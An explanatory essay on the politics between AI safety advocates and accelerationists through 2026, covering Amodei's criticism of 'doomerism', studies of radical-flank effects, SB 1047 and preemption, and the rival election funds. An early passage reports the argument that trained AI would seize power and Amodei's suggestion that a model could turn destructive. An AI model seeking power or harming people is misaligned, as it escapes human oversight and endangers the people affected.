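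Amodei blamed the style of earlier warnings for a backlash. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. He said they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought the backlash had been inevitable, and that it had polarised the issue and left politicians unable to act.

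Amodei also disagreed with the pessimists on technical grounds. They argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will eventually seize it. He replied that people had mistaken a vague argument with many hidden assumptions for proof. Anthropic's researchers had found that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motives from the texts they learn from, rather than pursuing a single goal. He still considered the danger real, because a model might become destructive for some stranger reason, such as deciding that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else.

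Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's history of the backlash a false narrative. In his view, people with power and money had coordinated most of the backlash, and the rest came with the passage of time, as many people decided the warnings were exaggerated because they were still alive. He found the warnings "extraordinarily restrained" on the whole, and thought accelerationists used far more religious language. Andreessen, for instance, had compared AI to the philosopher's stone. Mowshowitz also thought it unfair to dismiss a logical argument because it resembled science fiction, particularly since Amodei's essay opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

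Mowshowitz conceded that some campaigners had overreached. He wrote that the pause letter was a mistake and that he had said so at the time. Three months earlier he had given a slightly different account, in which he refused to sign the letter because of its flaws but had at first welcomed it. Small inconsistencies like this are a reason to prefer documents from 2023 to later memories of that year, including Amodei's. E/acc began in July 2022, so the warnings of 2023 can't have started it, though they may have helped it grow.

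The rival clearly influenced Amodei's wording, because he would not have warned against doomerism unless he thought there were doomers. He may also have been trying to reassure officials, since Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025 after one of its executives spoke about the risks. Any influence on Amodei's policy is harder to find. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for building it is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on alone. Those reasons would hold however politely people had warned about AI. He also said that stronger measures might be justified if there were better evidence of imminent danger, and he cited that kind of evidence in September.

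### Which changes were replies

| Date | What changed | Does the text name the rival? | Best alternative cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Advocates of acceleration talk less about the cosmos and more about American dominance | Often | New speakers, Trump's return to office and strong Chinese models |
| January 2025 | Buterin adds liability and an emergency slowdown to d/acc | Yes, and he credits the critics | Rapid progress in AI during 2024 |
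| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute replaces its six-month pause with a conditional ban on superintelligence | The statement doesn't, though the launch announcement rejects the label "doomers" | An outdated limit and the search for wider support |
| November 2025 | Sacks coins "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Yes | AI's unpopularity with the American public |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns against "doomerism" | Yes, but no individuals | Anthropic's poor relations with the Trump administration |

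Buterin's revision passes all three tests. The objection came first, he names its source, and he changed the part of his argument that it concerned. But he already took the danger seriously and had asked people from both camps to read his work, so his revision doesn't show that safety advocates can persuade committed accelerationists. Sacks's phrase and Amodei's warning also pass the tests as changes of wording, though neither man seems to have changed his policy because of the people he was criticising.

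The evidence for the other two changes is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's drafts and emails could show why it abandoned the six-month pause. The change was at least partly a reply if staff discussed how to stop opponents from mocking the word "pause", but not if they mostly discussed poll results and which conservatives might sign. Interviews, especially with people who refused to sign an early version, would also help.

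Large collections of text can date a change more precisely, but they don't explain it by themselves. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traced the word "safety" through OpenAI's web pages. The company rarely used it before 2019. Use of the word rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, when it began to appear in phrases about risk and governance. But the pause letter, e/acc's growth and new interest from governments all came in those years, and any of them could have caused the rise.

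Newspapers are a useful comparison because most journalists belong to neither camp. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI as well as hopes for better health care. That study appeared in 2017, five years before e/acc, so both attitudes were spreading independently of the present quarrel. *Method, Mind, and Morality* combines interviews with large-scale text analysis, and researchers could study accelerationists the same way. They could count how often Sacks mentioned China on his podcast in the weeks before and after DeepSeek's release and each safety campaign, then interview him about the reasons.

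## Whether warnings and attacks strengthen the other side

A camp can help its opponents without changing their arguments. Safety advocates have worried about this for years, partly because some suspect their own warnings inspired the companies they now want to slow down.

### Warnings that attract builders

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of superintelligent AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

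In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans use Altman's remark to illustrate how a warning can backfire. They reason that AI is too complicated for most people to remember every detail, so listeners keep a simpler version. If an advocate says that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate the industry strictly, listeners may pass on only the claim that superintelligence is coming, which excites investors and entrepreneurs who want to be at the frontier. People who promote the technology can then use the short version for their own purposes.

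The researchers conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and spoke to 13 people both times. They also used software to find the main topics in about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and asked the interviewees about topics from early versions of this analysis. The interviews do show people simplifying, as those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks rather than both. However, one man said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely", and a warning that people ignore does little to strengthen the other side. The researchers state that they didn't measure how frames affect the development of AI, and they offer the mechanism as a plausible one for others to test.

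Most of the evidence for it is therefore Altman's post. He was in a position to know why people started OpenAI, though he may also have enjoyed saying that a critic had helped. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, gives a fuller account. It says early safety advocates thought that governments and companies would never agree to hold back. They hoped that a decent person who understood the danger would build superintelligence first, so they looked for likely people and tried to convince them. If this is right, the builders had heard the whole warning, including how much depended on who built superintelligence first, rather than misunderstanding a shortened version.

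Many of these builders were also safety advocates. In a survey that Transformer quotes, Daniel Filan of METR said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

People who hear a warning about AI in full seem to take in the danger. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who wanted the world to make reducing the risk a priority rose from 93% to 96%. But these people had chosen to attend and had heard a talk, a conversation and questions, so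 they were unlikely to misunderstand the warning. A survey like this would also miss the effect that Altman described. A warning might persuade almost everyone who hears it and still backfire if one listener in ten thousand starts an AI company.

Warnings about AGI probably did more to attract investors when few people had heard of it. By 2025 several companies had made superintelligence their stated goal, and investors no longer needed Yudkowsky's warnings to learn about it. SoftBank's shares fell after Altman endorsed pacing in September 2026, which suggests that its investors had also noticed the calls to slow down.

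### Open-source AI and the growth of e/acc

Safety advocates may also have given people a reason to organise against them. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, recruit students and try to keep some research and models secret. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought that all advocates do some of this, but that safety advocates did more than most because they reason about consequences, feel that time is short and focus on persuading elites.

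Ngo argues that outsiders tend to resist both sincere and selfish bids for power because they can't easily tell them apart. His examples include criticism of billionaire donors, "conspiratorial" journalism and objections from people in AI ethics about whose values AI systems would follow. He also lists an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meyer and Staggenborg similarly hold that a countermovement arises when a movement succeeds and threatens somebody's interests, but Ngo thinks people also object to the change in the balance of power itself.

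One reader of the post could see why the community's pursuit of power might have caused the other reactions, but not why it would have caused e/acc. In the comments, Ngo replied that e/acc had come together to defend open-source AI, partly because safety advocates had attacked it. He called this a "massive own goal" that might lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation if Donald Trump won.

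Another commenter thought Ngo was exaggerating, because accelerationists wanted technology to advance as fast as possible and would have fought safety advocates over any serious regulation, even if nobody had mentioned open-source models. Ngo answered that a few anonymous Twitter accounts are very different from an organised political force, and that having an enemy makes it much easier to turn the first into the second. Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for about a decade before it organised against them. He had seen e/acc flags with a dare to "come and take" AI chips. He also knew libertarians who had been too mature for internet memes but had moved towards e/acc because they shared its opposition to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom later vetoed.

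When the commenter asked for more evidence, Ngo said nothing "legible" came to mind and he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps. Others doubted that anyone could have avoided the fight. One wrote that accelerationists had probably looked for disagreements from the start, and that the safety community couldn't have stopped Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, from comparing open models to giving everyone nuclear weapons.

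The dispute over open-source AI could explain some of e/acc's later growth, but not how it began, because its founders were writing about thermodynamics in 2022. The flags daring the government to take people's chips are good evidence of a response to proposals to control chips, but they don't show how many people would have stayed out of politics without those proposals.

Ngo was right about the White House, but the Republican platform was already promising to repeal President Biden's order on AI in the month of his post, and Trump's later reasons for refusing new rules were growth and China. Ngo also expected governments, the wider public and even the labs themselves to want the labs regulated within a few years, unless supporters of regulation had made it toxic by then. In September 2026 the heads of several labs and a plurality of Americans wanted a slower pace. The quarrel with e/acc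 evidently hadn't turned them against the idea, though it may have turned some officials against it.

A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought Ngo's advice had turned out to be largely irrelevant. The reviewer argued that Americans sort nearly every prominent issue by party, so AI safety would have become more polarised as it became better known, however politely its advocates behaved. They would need publicity to pass laws, and that would make them enemies. Ngo's own emphasis also changed. In a later comment, he said the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured "AI safety", and he now wanted the community to become better at dealing with adversaries.

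### How radicals affect moderates

A movement's radicals can change how people see its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. A group that sends petitions may look reasonable next to people who throw stones, or the stone-throwing may make the whole movement look dangerous. Researchers can seldom tell which happened in a real campaign, because radicals may turn to extreme tactics when the moderates are already winning. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by describing invented groups to 2,772 people in two online experiments.

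Participants first read about a group that had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the group demanded either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. Activists using moderate tactics held peaceful marches. Those using radical tactics blocked offices and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and some advocated violence. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The other experiment had the same design but was about climate change.

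Support for the moderates was slightly higher when the first group used radical tactics than when it used moderate ones, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. It averaged 5.25 against 5.01 in the animal rights experiment, and 73.15 against 69.31 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. People were also more willing to act on the moderates' behalf (53.13 against 48.88), though only the climate experiment measured this. People who had read about radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it didn't.

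Radical demands had no clear effect on support for moderates in the animal rights and climate movements. This weakens the case for *Explaining the Joke*'s argument that fringe groups give moderates more room by widening the range of policies people will discuss, at least for PauseAI, which is radical only in its demands since its protests are legal and non-disruptive. If AI resembles animal rights and climate change, asking for a ban on superintelligence won't make Amodei's plan look moderate, though blocking the entrance to a data centre might.

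The design favoured the moderates because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. With more time in between, they might have remembered only that activists in that movement throw things. Opponents can also encourage people to confuse the groups. Simpson and colleagues expect such confusion to shrink the moderates' gain and perhaps turn it into a loss.

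Other experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three in which extreme protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Trump reduced support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that extreme protests made people like the protesters less but worry about climate change more. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises a further experiment, in which the radicals lost support and the moderates' gain was not statistically significant. Radicals fairly consistently harm their own group, but their effect on others varies.

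Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI activism. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the British research group Social Change Lab said there was almost no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Cathy Rogers, who works with the group, pointed to Insulate Britain in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Its activists blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, on which more moderate groups then made progress.

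AI activists have mostly been milder. In 2025 a few went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. But early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

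Moderates were already keeping their distance from violent talk. The Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Simpson and colleagues think such distancing could increase the moderates' gain.

The firebombing did limited damage, if any, to support for moderate policies. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules at all. Without a matching poll from before the attack, though, nobody can say whether it slightly helped or harmed the moderates.

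### The dispute over a mass movement

Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), accepted that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but he didn't think it could. The same donors would probably fund both the protesters and the policy experts, so opponents could blame the experts for whatever the protesters did.

Leicht also argued that a popular movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, as British campaigners for leaving the European Union had. Useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, and he noted that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been unworkable by 2025. Nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits if the numbers don't improve. To attract many people, the movement would also have to talk about jobs, the environment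 and dislike of technology companies, and these more popular causes could soon take it over.

Leicht also thought that safety advocates risked losing the credibility they already had. When senators rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, they believed that ordinary voters genuinely opposed it. If rich donors paid to organise such voters, officials could dismiss all of them as hired, including those who would have complained anyway. He preferred small groups with a particular constituency, such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people.

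Leicht's critics answered him in Transformer in spring 2026. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress will pass laws on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that organised groups will decide what is in them. Safety advocates need allies, McCoy argued, because they can't match the industry's money. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres concern the effects of a problem that safety advocates also want to solve, which is that a few billionaires have nobody to restrain them. Leicht feared that a broad coalition would drop extinction from its agenda. His critics replied that extinction wasn't really on the agenda yet, since it came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll.

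Research on messages gives the critics some support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a March 2026 experiment in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. In July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded how focus groups reacted to messages as they heard them. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Safety advocates may therefore be able to talk about jobs first without dropping extinction, at least in a message they write themselves, though coalition allies might leave out the future catastrophes.

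A partisan fight over AI could still make it harder to recruit supporters. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. This finding supports Leicht, who feared chaos in AI policy, but it also suggests that accelerationists would struggle to build a mass movement of their own.

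Leicht's forecasts had mixed results:

| What Leicht expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opponents would call public concern artificial | David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" two months later, and in 2026 he and his co-hosts suggested the backlash was a "psyop" |
| Officials would then discount real support | Trump called the danger a hoax, but polls still showed broad concern |
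| Moderates would suffer for the acts of radicals | A suspect in the firebombing had used PauseAI's forum, without visible damage to support for safety measures |
| Other causes would take the movement over | No large safety movement existed for them to take over |

Sacks's accusation isn't good evidence that movement-building backfires, though it appears to support Leicht. Sacks relied on a map of donors and the organisations they fund, most of which were not trying to organise mass protests. Leicht had written that officials were already watching where the money went. Officials could have made the same charge even if PauseAI had never held a protest.

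The protests were also too small to test most of what Leicht predicted. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and a march past Anthropic's office in March drew a couple of hundred at most. The low turnout partly supports his view that the issue suits experts better than crowds, but McCoy would blame the message. Company heads called for a slower pace that September after an accident, and the marches had little to do with it.

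### An April Fools' joke

On 1 April 2025 a member of PauseAI suggested on the forum LessWrong that accelerationists and safety advocates had both chosen the wrong tactics. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* draws on the example of nuclear power, which stagnated for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It argues that accelerationists who think long-term should accept reasonable safety measures now, because a disaster could frighten the public into a broad slowdown that might last for decades. It also argues that safety advocates should worry that rules against small harms will ease the way to a catastrophe by preventing the accidents that would alarm people in time.

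The author disowned the argument at the end of the post and rebutted it seriously in *Explaining the Joke*, which argues that how people respond to an accident depends on the ideas they already have, and that officials reach for policies somebody has already prepared. Waiting also lets businesses come to depend on AI, as they did on fossil fuels, which makes later restrictions more expensive. *Explaining the Joke* adds that even a five-minute pause would mean a great deal if governments around the world agreed on it and enforced it, because they could do so only if the public understood AI and politicians acted on the public's concerns. People in that world would be much better placed to make good decisions.

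The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the kind of accident the joke was about, though it did almost no harm. Altman and Amodei responded by asking for a slower pace, which is what an accelerationist should fear, but Trump and Sacks dismissed the alarm. People therefore interpreted the attack much as the rebuttal had predicted. Preparation also mattered, because the executives could borrow the word "pacing" from their own employees.

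## Rival election funds and the fight over state AI laws

In the 2026 US elections, two networks of political funds spent more than $110 million between them, one supporting faster AI development and the other stricter rules. Their dated filings show which side acted first, which is seldom clear from essays and podcasts. Their dispute began with a bill in California.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No known model was yet that large. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack.

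The bill had an unusual mix of supporters and opponents. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it or raised concerns. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

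Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared the bill to the rule that drug companies must run clinical trials before selling a medicine. Opponents talked more about who should regulate AI and what harm regulation would do than about whether AI was dangerous. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims but wanted federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Its chief strategy officer also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the requirements premature in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Defenders of open-source AI feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

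Both sides had polls they could cite. When YouGov told American voters that the bill would make companies test for dangers such as biological weapons, 78% supported it. Only 28% supported it in a California Chamber of Commerce poll that mentioned fines for small start-ups and "orders from state bureaucrats".

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than their use. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the public might feel falsely secure. He shared the opponents' worry about innovation but rejected their main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

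Newsom's later decisions suggest that he minded the burdens on companies more than the size threshold. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports. One of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's advice in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require annual audits or a shutdown capability. Like SB 1047, it applies only to models trained with enormous computing power.

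New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. After the veto of SB 1047, Nathan Calvin, whose group had co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement on the California State Senate website that it had "inspired a national movement". Safety advocates had learned from the bill that they could get much further in state capitals than in Congress.

### Preemption

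Preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a national standard and forbid states to go beyond it, or set a minimum and let them add to it. It can also stop states from enforcing their own laws without replacing them. House Republicans tried this in 2025 by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

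By October, supporters of the moratorium were planning another attempt, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order can't override them by itself. The following June he and congressional leaders were again pushing for legislation, according to Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026).

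Federal preemption of state AI laws became the main dispute because the states had passed the only American laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. A company that dislikes those laws would rather lobby Congress once than fight fifty legislatures. If Congress overrode them, safety advocates would lose nearly everything they had won. The subject also suits people who want to sound moderate, since they can favor a single national rulebook without opposing safety, or defend a state's right to make its own rules without supporting a pause.

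The argument that state laws create a "patchwork" is older than either election network, and any industry that sells across state lines might use it. Safety advocates gave AI companies a reason to use it by getting state laws passed. Strict state bills on privacy or hiring would have provoked the same complaint, so the companies are responding to the advocates' laws rather than to their vision of the future.

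### Two networks with the same design

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group's organisers explicitly copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and share a strategist with it. Fairshake builds a huge reserve, spends heavily against a few opponents and supports allies in both parties. Other politicians can then see that they might be targeted too if they oppose the industry.

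A few months later the former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, formed Public First. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes it as a response to Leading the Future, and its structure is almost identical:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that works in Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm that works in Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
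| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million together), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $20 million), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Main demand | One national framework in place of state rules | Transparency rules, and no preemption without adequate federal safeguards |

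The resemblance doesn't prove that Public First copied its rival, since both could have learned from Fairshake. Anthropic's explanation of its gift is better evidence. When the company announced the $20 million in February 2026, it cited the "vast resources" that had gone to groups opposed to regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The AI industry funds both networks. Scripps News (2026) reported in September that half of Public First Action's $80 million had come from Anthropic, but in June a source told Axios that the company had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. If both reports are right, Anthropic doubled its contribution over the summer. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains that Anthropic barred the use of its original gift to influence federal elections. But money given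 for other work can free up other donors' money for advertisements, and most of those donors are unknown.

Many of the networks' advertisements don't mention AI. American Mission's first ad, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, called him a "Trump Conservative" and promised to "defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. In examples from ArcaMax (2026), Public First's side quoted Trump's praise of Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and Leading the Future's side told Oregon Democrats that Representative Val Hoyle stood up to "big pharma". AI ranked 29th when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, which would have given both networks a reason to talk about something else.

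This makes the advertisements poor evidence about competing visions of AI, because a donor who wants to persuade the public that AI is safe, or that it isn't, has to mention AI. Both networks seem mainly to have wanted to elect members of Congress who would be grateful to them.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former employee of the data company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. By January, Think Big was running an advertisement that instead attacked his work for Palantir. City & State (2026) reports that he responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of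 Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers, so the criticism was presumably meant to sway Manhattan Democrats rather than made on principle.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles federal filings, shows that Think Big spent first. It began on 10 December and had spent more than $1 million against Bores before Jobs and Democracy spent anything for him, on 17 February. In early June the tracker still showed Think Big ahead, with $4.2 million to Jobs and Democracy's $3.0 million. Public First's side then overtook it. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First's lead committee about $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June, and on 12 June, according to Transformer, that committee passed $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. In total, Jobs and Democracy spent $15.0 million for Bores, and Think Big spent $8.2 million against him.

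So Public First's side was responding to its rival at first, though it may also have waited until February because it had little money before then. By June it was trying to win rather than just match its rival, and that effort took more than half of what its two party arms spent on candidates all year.

Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. The governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on advertising for him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The $27 million in that headline includes about $4 million from smaller groups that supported Bores. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the district would have sent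 a supporter of AI regulation to Congress whichever network had won.

Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, argued that the attacks had backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had carried him close to winning. Bores and his campaign said they had never planned to make AI safety the campaign's central theme, according to The Verge Today (2026), so his opponents and his wealthy supporters helped make it one.

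Calvin may be right about the votes, but he was on Bores's side, and little-known candidates often start in single digits. Bores also had about $19 million of outside help. The best time to look for a backlash is between 10 December and 17 February, when Think Big was attacking and Jobs and Democracy hadn't yet replied. Frequent polls from those ten weeks, especially ones that recorded whether voters had seen the advertisements, could separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the later support.

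The race had clearer effects on donors. Public First's organisers said anger at their rival's spending had helped them raise $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have an incentive to say this. But Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, and he had no obvious reason to make that up.

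### Forty-one of 48, and ten of 17

Bloomberg's count after the November elections, which NDTV Profit carried, seems at first to show that Leading the Future did much better:

| | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own figures | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The spending figures are also hard to compare because Public First's two party arms reported only about $26 million in independent spending on candidates. The rest presumably went to things like issue advertising.

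A fund's win rate depends on how likely its candidates already were to win, as well as on how much its money helped. Suppose a fund backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its advertising has no effect. Leading the Future did back many strong favorites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that two of the Republicans it supported for the Senate, Julia Letlow and Kevin Hern, were already frontrunners with Trump's endorsement. Pro-Israel groups had a similar record this year. Despite several expensive defeats, 169 of the 185 candidates they backed won, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026).

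A safe seat can still have a close primary, and money probably matters more in primaries because fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. But by July the two networks' candidates had won primaries at nearly the same rate, and the gap between the networks opened later, in the general election. According to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, the candidates Leading the Future supported had 25 primary wins and one loss, and Public First's had ten wins and one loss.

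Leading the Future lost most of its risky bets in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reports in WIRED and TechCrunch. Its network spent about $5 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. It spent little on other close races. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS (2026).

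To measure either network's effect on elections, researchers would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the network spent money on the race, and with results in similar races neither network entered. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### The Democratic wave and the anger over data centres

Democrats won control of Congress, and many of their candidates campaigned against technology companies. Graham's defeat is little evidence of what the $5 million achieved, because Republicans lost almost every close race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide offices there. Public First benefited from the Democratic gains. One of its winning candidates, Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law, was a Democrat running for a Republican-held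 seat.

AI was only one cause. Trump and Vance admitted that the war with Iran had hurt their party, and Vance also blamed the cost of living, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Palestine groups celebrate historic US election victories*.

Voters cared more about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, than about anything either network advertised. In November they approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres or related construction. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a Republican memo that called data centres "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also lost, although he had announced a stop to new permits.

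The networks can't have started this anger. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how high electricity bills had already helped Democrats win elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia in November 2025, a month before Leading the Future's first candidate advertisements. Most of the anger also wasn't about the dangers that safety advocates describe. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, presented in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other nuisances, and 10% the price of power and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

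The survey also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences. Opposition to data centres may have led some people to favour Democrats, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have adopted their candidate's position on data centres. A single survey can't show which came first.

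### Whether AI has become a party issue

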